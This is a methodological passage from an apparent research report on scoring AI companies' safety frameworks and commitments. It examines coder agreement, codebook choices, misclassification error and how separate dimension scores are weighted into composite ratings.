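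The second coders were also Claude models. First, Zhu ran the original model three more times on all the commitments. Fresh runs of that model, which did not see the earlier codes, then recoded the 249 rows on which any rerun had disagreed with Zhu. Finally, two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha. Its announcement column covers only cases where all three answers were possible.

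| Comparison | Material change | Outcome | Announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three reruns with one another | 0.92–0.94 | 0.90–0.91 | 0.76–0.80 |
| Fresh runs with Zhu, 249 disputed rows | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Two other models with Zhu, 50-row sample | 0.94 and 1.00 | 0.92 and 0.92 | 0.59 and 0.60 |
| The two other models with each other | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.79 |

The alpha of 0.43 is less alarming than it looks, because it was calculated on the hardest rows and the fresh runs still agreed with Zhu on 93% of them. Alpha was low because 93% of these rows were material changes, which is an example of the prevalence problem.

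The announcement codes are the main weakness, with alphas of 0.59 and 0.60, below Krippendorff's lower limit. Because only 33 commitments in the sample offered all three answers, the 95% intervals run from about 0.3 to 0.8. The two models' codes also agreed with each other considerably more than with Zhu's. Models from the same company may interpret an unclear rule in the same way, much as coders trained together do.

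Disagreement over whether developers had announced their changes altered one of the main results. The reruns had marked changes as partly announced far more often than Zhu had. After re-examining the disputed rows and comparing them with the fresh runs, Zhu changed 125 announcement codes. The share of material changes that developers' accounts did not mention at all fell from 53% to 30%. When partly announced changes were also counted as silent, the share fell only from 67% to 64%. Agreement with the reruns on announcement rose from about 0.70 to about 0.85 across all rows, but some of this increase was to be expected, because Zhu had revised the codes after seeing where the reruns differed.

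Zhu acknowledges that no human coded independently, and that the checks therefore test whether the coding is consistent with the codebook more than whether it is free of Zhu's own expectations. The study does at least report more than the alphas for material change, which alone would have given readers no reason to doubt the announcement codes.

### Coders outside the team

In all these studies, the coders belonged to the team that designed the scoring. Their agreement is good evidence that members of one team can apply the rules in much the same way, especially for items about whether a company has disclosed a definite fact. It is weaker evidence that people outside the team would reach the same scores from the written rules. Bommasani and colleagues raised the possibility of using outside scorers in future editions, but team members did the scoring again in 2025.

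The figures also provide little evidence of how consistently people can judge the strength of a commitment, since neither the transparency index nor the White House study scores it. Zhu's outcome codes are the closest to a strength score, because they depend partly on a scale from "must" and "will" down to "may" and "recommend". The alphas of about 0.9 are encouraging, but they measure agreement among models, or between models and the codebook's author, on whether a clause became weaker between versions. Judging the strength of a single clause without an earlier version for comparison may be harder.

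Outside coders could test this without much new material. Zhu released the 50-commitment sample with its instructions so that people could code it. SaferAI's frameworks and checklists are public, so two people who had not read the rationales could separately score a sample of the 780 items. The White House team published all 480 final scores and its reasons for them, but not the two authors' original scores. The original scores would be enough to calculate an exact kappa and show which companies' totals depended most on the discussions.

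## Codebook choices that change a score

Outside coders can show whether a codebook's rules are clear, but not whether other reasonable rules would have given different scores. Two teams could score the same frameworks, each with perfect agreement among its own coders, and still publish different rankings. Their codebooks might differ on the coding unit, the distance between score levels, how to score a topic that a framework doesn't mention, which documents count as evidence, or how to rank verbs such as "will" and "may".

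### The coding unit

Some units of analysis favour long texts and others favour short ones. Suppose a codebook covers ten topics. Company A's short framework makes four promises, all firm and each on a different topic. Company B's long framework makes 40 promises, of which 20 are firm, and the firm ones cover eight of the topics.

| What the coders count | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firm promises | 4 | 20 |
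| Share of promises that are firm | 100% | 50% |
| Share of topics with a firm promise | 40% | 80% |

Counting firm promises favors longer documents. Scoring the share of promises that are firm avoids this, but company B could then double its score by deleting its 20 weak promises, without committing to anything new. Scoring by topic, as SaferAI does with its 65 criteria, gives no credit for repetition, though a longer text is still more likely to contain a suitable passage on each topic. With a single grade for the whole document, each coder must decide how much to adjust for length. Real frameworks vary enough for this to matter. Zhu traced 73 commitments in the first version of Anthropic's policy and 17 in Naver's 2024 framework, which is public only as an English summary.

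Zhu's figures on unannounced changes show how the choice of unit affects results on real texts. With each commitment as a unit, developers did not fully announce 64% of material changes. With each section as a unit, the figure falls to 49% for the same texts and codes, because a section counts as announced if the developer announced any change in it. If a section instead counts as unannounced when more than half of its changes are, the figure is 58%. Both units are defensible, since counting by commitment suits a reader who relies on a particular promise and counting by section suits someone reading the whole document.

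A commitment coded as one unit can also become stricter in one respect and looser in another. Zhu coded these mixed cases as weakened. Under that rule, 75% of the 306 material changes to existing commitments were weakenings, which included removals and moves to other documents. Leaving out the 54 mixed cases would reduce the share to 70%, and counting them as strengthened would reduce it to about 58%. Smaller units would separate the two changes, but a clause with many parts would then count several times.

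Weighting pledges equally, rather than indicators, can also change a ranking. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* gives one point for each of its 30 indicators, and Google scores 77% and Microsoft 73%. If each of the eight pledges counts equally instead, Microsoft leads Google by 74% to 72%, and the average for all companies falls from 53% to 49%. Google passed one more indicator than Microsoft on each of three pledges, and Microsoft passed one more than Google on each of two others. Those two pledges have only two and three indicators, so each indicator in them counts for more when the pledges are weighted equally.

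### The distance between levels

SaferAI's seven levels rank frameworks, but averaging the scores also depends on the size of the gaps between levels. Moving from 50% to 75% adds two and a half times as much to a score as moving from 0% to 10%. Stelling and colleagues wanted precision near zero, which is a good reason to have a level between "no mention" and "partially addressed", but it doesn't establish that the level should be worth 10 points rather than the 17 that even spacing would give. A better argument for 10 is that a company that barely acknowledges a subject has committed to almost nothing.

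The distances between levels matter for the two criteria on known risks. One criterion is how well a framework covers the risks described in the research literature, and the other is whether it justifies leaving any out. Each makes up half of a combined score. Equal steps would put the seven levels at 0, 17, 33, 50, 67, 83 and 100, and the last column of the table shows the combined score recalculated with these values.

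| Company | Known risks covered | Exclusions justified | Combined score, published levels | Combined score, equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 75% | 50% | 62.5% | 58.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 10% | 42.5% | 41.7% |
| Anthropic | 50% | 25% | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| G42 | 25% | 25% | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| xAI, Magic | 50% | 0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Meta, NVIDIA | 25% | 10% | 17.5% | 25.0% |
| Amazon, Microsoft, Naver | 25% | 0% | 12.5% | 16.7% |
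| Cohere | 10% | 10% | 10.0% | 16.7% |

OpenAI ranks first however the levels are spaced, because no company has a higher level on either criterion. Google DeepMind leads Anthropic only if the step from 50% to 75% is worth more than the step from 10% to 25%. With equal steps, the two companies tie, and G42, which has low levels on both criteria, moves ahead of xAI and Magic, which have a middling level on one and nothing on the other.

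These two criteria make up only 10% of the overall score, so most of the changes hardly affect it. But OpenAI's lead over Anthropic on these criteria shrinks from 25 points to about 17, which would add 0.8 points to Anthropic's overall lead of about one point. Recoding the other criteria could enlarge or reverse that effect.

A three-level scale has the same problem. In October 2023 the British government published 42 recommended practices for AI safety, and six companies published their safety policies the same day. In *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues gave each company two points for a practice it met, one for a practice it "maybe" met and none for a failure. "Maybe" expresses the scorers' doubt, but it counts as half a success in the total. A company with 42 maybes would get 50%, the same as a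 company that clearly met 21 practices and failed the other 21. OpenAI, at 74%, finished one point out of 84 behind Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so changing one of its scores from "maybe" to "meets" would have produced a three-way tie.

### Silence

When coders find nothing on a subject, they can score it as zero, mark it as unknown or treat it as not applicable. Zero is usually right when the score measures how binding a text is, because an unwritten promise can't bind its author. Zero is harder to justify when the score measures conduct, because a company may do something without publishing it.

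In the White House study, Apple scored zero for internal red-teaming because it described its tests without saying which risks they covered. It also scored zero for detecting insider threats, for which the researchers found no public evidence. The researchers argue that scoring on public evidence is justified because the companies made their pledges publicly and had expressed support for transparency. They also acknowledge that only the pledge on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and that companies may have security reasons for keeping some practices private.

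Apple had the lowest score, 13%, after passing four of the 30 indicators. The researchers found no relevant evidence on 14. Three of these concern duties to publish, so finding nothing published counts as a failure. If the other 11 were excluded as unknown, Apple would score 4 out of 19, or 21%. Reporting a range of 13% to 50% would be more informative, because Apple may meet anywhere from none to all of those 11 in private. Excluding unknown indicators would also give companies a reason to withdraw documents that show they only partly kept a pledge, since doing so could raise their scores.

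Some zeros come from misunderstandings. Anthropic lost points in the British review because it apparently thought a section on data controls covered only its users' data, so it wrote nothing about how it collects and audits training data. Its zeros in that section are weak evidence about its actual practice.

Fourteen of the 16 companies got full marks for the pledge to watermark or label AI-generated audio and images, and the average score was 92%, the highest for any pledge. But eight of those 14 got full marks by default because the pledge didn't apply to them, as they made no models that generate audio or images. Of the eight companies that did make such models, six got full marks.

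Cohere was one of these. It passed 13 of the 30 indicators, including all four on watermarking.

| Treatment of the four watermarking indicators | Cohere's score |
|---|---|
| Passed by default, as published | 13 of 30 (43%) |
| Not applicable, so dropped | 9 of 26 (35%) |
| Failed | 9 of 30 (30%) |

The default also affects Cohere's rank. Stability AI, which makes image models and passed three of the four indicators, scored 37% overall. It ranks behind Cohere in the published ranking but would rank ahead if the inapplicable items were dropped. Near the top, Anthropic's lead over Google would shrink from 3.3 points to 0.3, since Anthropic also got its four watermarking points by default.

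Dropping the items that don't apply to a company, and stating how many remain, is more honest than giving the points by default. A default pass gives a company credit for doing nothing, and a reader who sees 43% will assume that Cohere took action on 13 indicators. Giving the points does keep all companies scored on the same list, and a company that makes no images has, in a strict sense, kept a promise to watermark them because it can't have broken it. The study's finding that companies did best on watermarking holds either way, because the eight companies to which the pledge applied averaged 84%.

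### Which documents count

SaferAI's first rating drew on everything a company had published. Its later rating used only frameworks, so that it would score lasting commitments and not favour companies that publish a lot. A third reason to score only frameworks, given by Stelling and colleagues, is that model cards vary so much in detail, even between models from the same company, that scoring them consistently would have been difficult.

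A drawback is that practices recorded outside a company's framework receive no credit. In 2022 Anthropic published research on open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for problems without a fixed list of risks. Its framework does not mention the practice, so Anthropic scores 0% for searching for unknown risks. Stelling and colleagues argue that the research may describe an experiment that Anthropic has since stopped. They may be right, but excluding the research has a visible effect on the score. The criterion for internal searches makes up 3.5% of the overall score, so even a level of 50% would add 1.75 points, more than the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI might also gain if other documents counted. It too scores 0%, and the scheme on which SaferAI based its criteria cites one of OpenAI's model cards as a starting point for this kind of search.

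Scoring only a company's safety framework and leaving out other documents can also make a score too generous. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card. A rating based only on the framework credits xAI for the promise but deducts nothing for the failure to keep it.

A company's score may depend heavily on which documents the raters consider. SaferAI gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, another public scorecard, gives Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on explicit commitments in frameworks, whereas other assessments also consider safety research and model cards. But the two scorecards also use different criteria, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the documents. Comparing SaferAI's own two ratings can't isolate it either, because the first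 used a scale from 0 to 5 and did not cover governance. To measure the effect, researchers would have to apply the same codebook to both sets of documents.

Coders who read only one document will also record a removal when a company has moved a commitment to another document. In version 3 of its policy, Anthropic dropped its plans for security audits, but a separate compliance document describes regular independent reviews. Zhu consulted companion documents and coded such cases as relocations, which still count as weakenings. There were only eight relocations, and excluding them leaves the share of weakenings at 75%.

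The White House study accepted many kinds of document from the companies themselves but excluded leaks, news reports and outside analysis, so each company controlled the evidence for its own score. It also gave companies points for positive steps even when their other actions worked against those steps. Meta passed the indicator on protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, even though, according to the study, end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Meta might have scored zero under a codebook that allowed contrary evidence, but coders would then have had to decide how much harm cancels out a positive step.

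### "Will", "may" and "we test"

Any codebook that scores the strength of wording has to rank verbs. Zhu uses four levels. The strongest contains "must", "will", "commit to" and present-tense descriptions of practice, such as "we test". Below it are "intend", "aim" and "expect", then "may", "could" and "consider", and finally "recommend" and "encourage".

"Will" is uncontroversially stronger than "may", and changing one to the other can affect several scores at once. In February 2025, xAI's framework committed the company to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but by August it read "we may notify". Stelling and colleagues lowered xAI's scores on four criteria because of this and other shifts to discretionary wording.

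The present tense is harder to rank. Zhu puts it at the top because policy documents normally use it for standing commitments. If a company writes "we test every model before release" in its framework and then releases an untested model, most readers would call that a breach. Ranking "we will test" above "we test" would also penalise a company for its drafting style when its procedure is the same as a competitor's. Some present-tense rules are very specific, such as xAI's stated criterion for deployment in December 2025, "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2" on MASK, a test of whether models lie.

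The argument against ranking present-tense statements highly is that they can become out of date without anyone breaking a promise. Like a model card, such a statement may record only what a company was doing at the time. If a company writes "we work with outside testers" and stops a month later, it can reply that the sentence was true when it was published. A high rank could also encourage lawyers to replace "we will" with a description that is easier to abandon.

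Whether a present-tense statement should be read as a rule or a description probably depends on the rest of the sentence. "We test every model before release" works as a rule because it specifies which models are tested and when. "We work with outside testers" specifies neither, so it is closer to a description. But having coders judge each sentence this way is likely to reduce their agreement.

How a codebook treats present-tense sentences can change a score substantially. Suppose a framework has 12 "will" commitments, 20 present-tense sentences and 8 "may" commitments, and that "will" earns one point and "may" earns none. If each present-tense sentence earns a full point, the framework scores 32 out of 40, or 80%. If each earns half a point, as "aim" does, the score is 22 out of 40, or 55%. If coders exclude these sentences as descriptions, the score is 12 out of 20, or 60%. Readers could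 calculate all three scores if the codebook gave the present tense its own code.

Even a perfect ranking of verbs would miss many changes in strength. In June 2026 xAI replaced its numerical honesty criterion with a statement that it "applies" acceptance criteria to each risk. Both versions are in the present tense, so they rank the same, but the second has no number that an outsider could check. Zhu considered coding only verb strength but rejected the idea because most material changes were to other things, such as a commitment's scope, who carries it out or what follows from a test result.

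## Coder error and what it does to a score

Even when a codebook is clear, coders sometimes misapply it, and their errors affect the total scores. There is little evidence on how often this happens with AI safety frameworks. Political scientists know more about it, because one project has been turning parties' election programmes into numbers since 1979 and other researchers have tested its coders.

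### The coding of party manifestos

According to *Manifesto Coding Instructions* (Volkens, 2002), the members of the Manifesto Research Group at first collected their own data and relied on group discussions to keep the coding consistent. In 1989 the work continued as the Comparative Manifesto Project, which a research centre in Berlin paid for. The project came to rely on hired coders, who train on a test text in its handbook.

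A coder splits a programme into quasi-sentences, each of which makes a single point, and puts each into one of 56 categories. The project's best-known product is a left-right score, which is the percentage of quasi-sentences in 13 right-wing categories minus the percentage in 13 left-wing ones, so it can run from −100 to 100.

*Day 3*, a set of lecture slides by Benoit (2011), uses a passage by New Zealand's National Party from the project's training material. The table paraphrases the passage's seven quasi-sentences and gives the code that each has in the master coding, which the project treats as correct.

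| Quasi-sentence | Master code | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| High inflation will ruin the economy | Economic orthodoxy | Right |
| The cost of living is the most important economic issue | Economic orthodoxy | Right |
| People without jobs are a waste of productive effort | Productivity | Neither |
| The party supports full employment | Economic goals | Neither |
| It also supports the dignity of labour | Labour groups | Left |
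| It does not accept unemployment as a tool of economic policy | Labour groups | Left |
| It will restore the National Development Council | Corporatism | Neither |

Two quasi-sentences count as right and two as left, so the passage scores 0. The fourth and sixth are both about unemployment but have different codes. A coder who put the sixth under economic goals, like the fourth, would raise the score to 14.

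One code matters much less in a whole programme, but nearly every programme has only one coder, who codes it once. In *Coder Reliability and Misclassification in the Human Coding of Party Manifestos*, Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit (2012) therefore had trained coders recode sample texts from the project, measured how consistent the coders were, and compared their codings with the master codings. Benoit's slides give early results for 17 coders on a British text and 12 on one from New Zealand. On one test, the master coding had a left-right score of 25.2 and the median coder's score was 5.96, so a party that the project placed clearly on the right would have looked close to the centre.

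Those coders worked on texts already divided into quasi-sentences. When coders divided a text themselves, their counts of quasi-sentences had a standard deviation of 19, so the recoding test leaves out the error that comes from dividing the text.

The reliability figure that the project published with its data could be high even when a coder made many errors. Benoit explains that it was the correlation between a coder's category percentages on the training text and those in the master coding. Suppose the master coding puts the first ten quasi-sentences under labour groups and the last ten under economic goals, and a coder does the reverse. Every code is wrong, but each category still has 50% of the text, so the correlation is perfect.

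Mikhaylov and colleagues conclude that misclassification is "a serious and systemic problem" and that the project should greatly simplify its categories. But new codes would then no longer match those for decades of older programmes.

McDonald and Budge's *Getting it (approximately) right (and center and left!)*, a reply from the project's side, argues that the project's estimates have held up across a wide range of research. It accepts that all estimates contain error, but says that one of the two existing assessments of random error strongly overstates the data's reliability and the other understates it. Its method extends classical test theory, which treats each score as a true value plus an error. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true differences. If errors have a standard deviation of 5 points, reliability is 0.80 among parties whose true positions have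 a standard deviation of 10, but only 0.50 if that standard deviation is 5. Equally careful coders would therefore produce less reliable scores for a group of similar safety frameworks than for a varied one.

The project has also become more open. Merz, Regel and Lewandowski report in *The Manifesto Corpus* that before 2009 its dataset contained only the frequency of each category in a programme. The project later released the coded texts, so outsiders can now check a code against the words it describes. In *The best of both worlds*, Lehmann and Burst of the Berlin centre look at using automatic classifiers to improve the human coding.

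### The misclassification matrix

A misclassification matrix shows, for each correct code, how often coders assign each of the possible codes. Mikhaylov and colleagues estimated these rates by comparing their test codings with the master codings. An invented matrix for commitments in safety frameworks might look like this:

| Correct code | Coded as firm | Coded as an intention | Coded as discretionary |
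|---|---|---|---|
| Firm ("will") | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Intention ("aim to") | 25% | 65% | 10% |
| Discretionary ("may") | 5% | 15% | 80% |

Suppose 30% of a framework's commitments are firm, 40% are intentions and 30% are discretionary. The share that coders record as firm will on average be

0.30 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.25 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.385,

or 38.5% instead of 30%. The matrix also shows where the excess comes from. Coders are reading "aim to" as firm, so the team should rewrite that rule and can leave the others alone. A single agreement figure such as kappa would not show this.

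With only two codes, firm and not firm, the effect of error follows from a short formula. Let *p* be the true share of firm commitments and *e* the chance of a wrong code, the same in both directions. Coders correctly record (1 − e)p as firm and wrongly add e(1 − p), so

observed share = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p.

If coders misread 10% of commitments of each type (e = 0.1), a framework whose commitments are 90% firm scores 82%, and one whose commitments are 10% firm scores 18%. The gap between them shrinks from 80 percentage points to 64. Errors pull scores toward 50% because coders misread more commitments of whichever type is more common.

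Something similar could have happened in the manifesto test. Random errors pull a left-right score towards zero if the wrong codes fall evenly across left and right. But random errors alone would lower the score from 25.2 to 5.96 only if coders miscoded about three-quarters of the quasi-sentences. Either their error rate was very high or their codes leaned to the left of the master coding. The master coding could also be wrong, since one person produced it.

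Shrinkage doesn't change the ranking on average if the error rate is the same for every framework. But vague documents are harder to code. Suppose company A's framework is 90% firm but confusingly written, and coders get 20% of its commitments wrong. Company B's is 80% firm and clear, and they get 5% wrong. Company A will score about 74% and company B about 77%, so company B will probably rank first.

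Coders may also err mostly in one direction. If they read "may" as "will" in 20% of cases but never make the opposite mistake, the observed share of "will" commitments is 0.2 + 0.8p, where p is the true share.

| True share of firm commitments | Observed, 10% error in both directions | Observed, 20% of "may" read as "will" |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 92% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 10% | 18% | 28% |

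The gap between the strongest and weakest frameworks is 64 points in both cases, but one-way error raises every score, and it raises the weakest framework's score most. This matters little for ranking frameworks but a great deal for judging whether most of a company's commitments are firm, because a framework whose true share of firm commitments is 40% would score 52%.

None of the AI studies published an error rate, but their agreement figures allow a rough estimate for the yes-or-no scores. If two coders make errors independently at the same rate e, exactly one of them is wrong, and so they disagree, in 2e(1 − e) of cases. The coders of the White House commitments disagreed on 24.4% of scores, which gives an error rate of about 14%. The coders of the 2025 transparency index disagreed on 10.6%, which gives about 6%. If the White House errors were equally common in both directions, then on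 either coder's original scores a company that had done nothing would have passed 14% of the indicators on average, and one that had done everything would have passed 86%. The team's discussions presumably corrected some of these errors. The estimate is too low if the coders tended to make the same mistakes.

Settling disputed codes by discussion also hides how uncertain those codes were. Grimmer, King and Superti (2015) show in *The Unreliability of Measures of Intercoder Reliability* that researchers can severely bias their results if they improve their coding until agreement passes a threshold and then resolve the remaining disputes arbitrarily. The White House team could have published two totals for each company, one counting only the indicators that both coders had passed and one counting those that at least one coder had passed. For the average company, the two would have been 24 percentage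 points apart.

A team that knows its error rate can reverse the shrinkage:

p = (observed share − e) / (1 − 2e).

At *e* = 0.1, this correction turns 82% back into 90%. But it also turns an observed share of 5% into an impossible −6%, and it enlarges random variation in the scores by a quarter. It also requires a good estimate of *e*, which requires a set of commitments whose correct codes are known. Zhu's sample of 50 commitments would be a start, but if coders miscoded five of them, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 22%.

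### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Random errors partly cancel when a score combines many criteria. Suppose a coder is one level out on a third of SaferAI's 65 criteria, too high as often as too low, and each error changes the criterion's score by 25 points. The standard deviation of the error on a criterion is then about 14 points. If the criteria have equal weights and the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the error in the average is this divided by the square root of 65, or about 1.8 points. For the difference between two companies, it is about 2.5 points. That is larger than the one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI, but much smaller than the nine-point gap between OpenAI and G42.

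SaferAI's unequal weights would make the error somewhat larger, because a few heavily weighted criteria have a lot of influence. The narrow steps at the bottom of its scale would make the error smaller.

A coder's consistent bias doesn't average out across criteria. A coder who scores every criterion five points too high will produce a total five points too high, whether there are 65 criteria or 6,500. The ranking of companies stays the same if the coder is equally generous to all of them, but a coder may be generous only to some, such as those with polished documents. Nothing suggests that SaferAI's help in writing G42's framework affected the company's score, but if familiarity with the framework had led coders to interpret its vaguer passages generously, having many criteria would not have corrected the error.

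Errors can also be correlated when several criteria depend on the same passage. A coder who misread Amazon's short passage on red-teaming, for instance, could get three criteria wrong in the same direction. With 65 criteria, even a correlation of 0.1 between the errors on each pair would raise the typical error in the average from 1.8 points to 4.9.

### Resampling a coded text

A party could express the same position in slightly different sentences, and its manifesto would then get a slightly different score. Benoit, Laver and Mikhaylov (2009), in *Treating words as data with error*, estimated this variation by bootstrapping, which simulates new samples from the existing one. For a manifesto with 200 quasi-sentences, a computer draws 200 codes at random from the manifesto's list of codes. It returns each code to the list before the next draw, so some codes appear several times and others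 not at all. It then recalculates the score and repeats the process many times. The standard deviation of the simulated scores is the standard error, a measure of the score's uncertainty.

Benoit and colleagues calculated standard errors for every category and scale in more than 3,000 manifestos, which previously had no measure of uncertainty. Researchers can merge these standard errors with their own data, as *CMP Random Error Estimates* explains. Accounting for this uncertainty can overturn published findings. Mikhaylov's (2009) thesis, *Measurement issues in the comparative manifesto project data set*, re-examined research on whether parties' positions influence public spending and found that uncertainty and the way researchers had built their scales could explain most of the positive results.

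To bootstrap a safety framework's score, a researcher would need only a list of its commitments and the code given to each. Zhu traced 73 commitments for Anthropic and 17 for Naver. If 60% of each company's commitments were firm, the 95% interval would extend about 11 percentage points either side of that figure for Anthropic and 23 for Naver. The two shares would have to differ by about 26 points before a reader could be confident that the difference was more than chance.

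Bootstrapping probably measures the wrong kind of uncertainty for a score of bindingness. A manifesto is evidence of a position that the party holds anyway and could have expressed equally well in other sentences, whereas a safety framework binds the company through the sentences it actually contains. If 10 of Naver's 17 commitments are firm, then 59% are firm, because the 17 are not a sample from a larger set. Bootstrapping would be more appropriate if the score were meant to estimate the company's general attitude to safety.

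Bootstrapping the codes also treats each one as correct. If the coder has read every "may" as "will", every simulated framework will contain the same mistake. A team with a misclassification matrix could keep the text fixed and randomly change the codes at the rates in the matrix to see how much of the uncertainty comes from coding.

### Modelling strict and erratic coders

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project at the University of Gothenburg, rates countries' political systems. Most of its raters are outside experts, who number more than 4,200. About five of them independently rate each country in each year on scales with ordered levels. *The V–Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026) describes the statistical model the project uses to combine these ratings instead of averaging them.

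In the model, each case has a true position on a continuous scale. An expert coder perceives that position with some random error, then chooses a level using personal cut-offs. Suppose the clause "we intend to pause" in a safety framework sits at 5.5 on a ten-point scale of firmness. A lenient coder calls anything above 5 firm, and a strict one requires 6. They give the clause different codes even if they understand it in the same way.

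The model estimates each coder's cut-offs from many cases. A coder who regularly rates the same texts lower than colleagues do probably has higher cut-offs, and the model adjusts for this. It also estimates how erratic each coder is and gives erratic coders less influence. Marquardt and Pemstein (2017), in *IRT models for expert-coded panel data*, found that models of this type recover true positions at least as well as other standard methods. The model produces an interval around each estimate. V-Dem advises that if two intervals don't overlap, readers can be confident that measurement error does not explain the difference.

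The model requires several people to score the same material independently, so it can't be fitted to SaferAI's single initial scores. Even with five coders, a dozen frameworks would provide very little data for each criterion. On a seven-level scale, each coder has six cut-offs and a level of random error, which makes 35 unknowns for the five coders. The positions of the 12 frameworks bring the total to 47, and there would be only 60 scores to estimate them from. Fitting the model would therefore require assuming in advance that the coders were much alike. Pooling all 65 criteria would give a much better ratio, with 3,900 scores for 815 unknowns. But pooling assumes that a coder is equally strict on every subject, and a security specialist may well be stricter on containment than on governance.

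Producing 3,900 scores would take five times as many first readings as SaferAI's team made. Non-experts could perhaps do some of this work. Benoit, Conway and colleagues (2016), in *Crowd-sourced Text Analysis*, had large numbers of non-experts interpret political texts and got results comparable to experts'. Non-experts could probably tell "will" from "may" in a safety framework too, though judging whether a company has shown that its security measures are sufficient takes more knowledge.

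A model of this kind can't detect a mistake that all the coders share, and the resulting scores will have narrow intervals. A team could guard against this by adding test clauses whose correct codes follow directly from the codebook and checking the coders' answers on those clauses.

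## Weighting separate dimensions into one number

Even when coders make no mistakes, somebody has to decide how scores on separate dimensions become one number. Suppose coders score frameworks from 0 to 100 on three features, giving more points for more specific wording, fewer conditions and fewer exit options. The usual way to combine the scores is the weighted arithmetic mean,

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃,

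where each *x* is a score and the weights *w* add up to 1. The main alternative is the weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the scores after raising each to the power of its weight:

S = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × x₃^w₃.

The table applies both to two invented frameworks, with equal weights.

| | Specificity | Few conditions | Few exit options | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
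| Company A | 90 | 50 | 10 | 50 | 36 |
| Company B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Company A's framework is very specific (90) but very easy to escape (10 on exit options). In the arithmetic mean, its specificity fully makes up for this, because a point of specificity is always worth a point on exit options. In the geometric mean, small changes offset each other when they are roughly equal in percentage terms. If company A fell from 10 to 9 on exit options, it would have to raise its specificity from 90 to 100 to keep the same overall score.

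The geometric mean seems closer to how commitments work, since an exact deadline is worth little if the chief executive can waive it. It also rewards a company more for improving its lowest score. Raising company A's exit score from 10 to 20 adds about 3 points to its arithmetic mean and 9 to its geometric mean. But a zero on any dimension makes the geometric mean zero, so using it means letting one total failure cancel everything else. A geometric mean of all 65 of SaferAI's criteria would give Anthropic and OpenAI, the two leaders, a score of zero, because both score 0% on searching internally for unknown risks.

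SaferAI's four dimension scores contain no zeros, so either an arithmetic or a geometric mean can combine them. Amazon and Microsoft tie at 18% in the published arithmetic average. A geometric mean would put Amazon ahead, 17% to 16%, because Microsoft scores only 7% on risk identification. It would also put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic, 33.0% to 32.4%.

In 2010, the United Nations switched to the geometric mean to combine life expectancy, education and income in its Human Development Index, so that a country's strength in one area would no longer fully make up for weakness in another (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011, *Ratings and rankings*).

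### Weights as exchange rates

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, says that weights are trade-offs in both arithmetic and geometric means. People usually read them as statements of importance instead. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli also describe the weights in weighted sums as trade-offs, but this is hardly independent support, since Saisana and Saltelli helped write the handbook.

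In a weighted sum, a dimension's weight is the amount that one more point on it adds to the total. If exit options have a weight of 0.4 and specificity has a weight of 0.2, two extra points on specificity exactly offset one point lost on exit options. Two frameworks with the same total therefore count as equal, however their points are spread across the dimensions.

The rate of exchange between two features depends on the units of their scales as well as on how important the team thinks each feature is. If the team shortens its specificity scale from 100 points to 10 and keeps the same weights, making up for one point lost on exit options still takes two points of specificity, but those two points equal 20 on the old scale. The rate is now ten times higher, although nobody has changed their mind about which feature matters more. A team that chooses weights is therefore deciding how much of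 one feature it will accept in place of another, even if it doesn't realise it.

Stelling and colleagues weighted each criterion by how important they judged it to be for risk management, then averaged the scores. Their four dimensions have equal weights, so a one-point gain in governance offsets a one-point loss in risk analysis. Anthropic could delete everything that earned its 21% for risk analysis and keep the same total by raising its governance score from 49% to 70%. A score of 70% is feasible, since a company that matched the best of its peers on every governance criterion would get 75%.

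One reply is that weights can express importance if the team asks experts a more precise question than which feature matters more. It could ask how many times more valuable it is to go from the worst possible score to the best on exit options than on specificity. If the experts say "twice", the weights are in the ratio of two to one, and importance here is the same thing as the exchange rate. This answers the objection, provided that the experts know what the ends of each scale mean.

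Another reply is to treat weights as votes. For each pair of companies, the one with the higher score on a dimension receives that dimension's weight, and the company with more total weight ranks higher. A surplus on one dimension then cannot compensate for a deficit on another, and Paruolo and colleagues accept that weights in such a system measure importance. But the method discards the size of every lead. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 14 points on governance and 3 on risk treatment, and OpenAI leads by 6 on risk identification and 7 on risk analysis, so under equal weights they tie at two votes each. With three or more companies, the results can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

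### Ways of choosing weights

Teams can choose weights in several ways, and the OECD handbook regards the result as a value judgement whichever they use.

| Method | Procedure | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | Every item counts the same | May hide the lack of any reason for the weights |
| Budget allocation | Experts divide a fixed number of points among the items | Too hard for experts when there are more than 10 to 12 items |
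| Pairwise comparison | Experts say how many times more important one item is than another, pair by pair | Answers can contradict each other |
| Principal components | A computer derives weights from the correlations between scores | Weights do not reflect anyone's view of what matters |

Budget allocation would suit a score with three or four dimensions. For SaferAI's 65 criteria, experts would have to divide the points in stages, first among dimensions and then within them.

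Pairwise comparison breaks the task into smaller questions, but 65 criteria make 2,080 pairs. The answers can also conflict. Suppose an expert says that exit options are three times as important as conditionality, and conditionality twice as important as specificity. Exit options should then be six times as important as specificity, but the expert may well say four. The team has to compromise between the answers, and the resulting weights may match none of them exactly.

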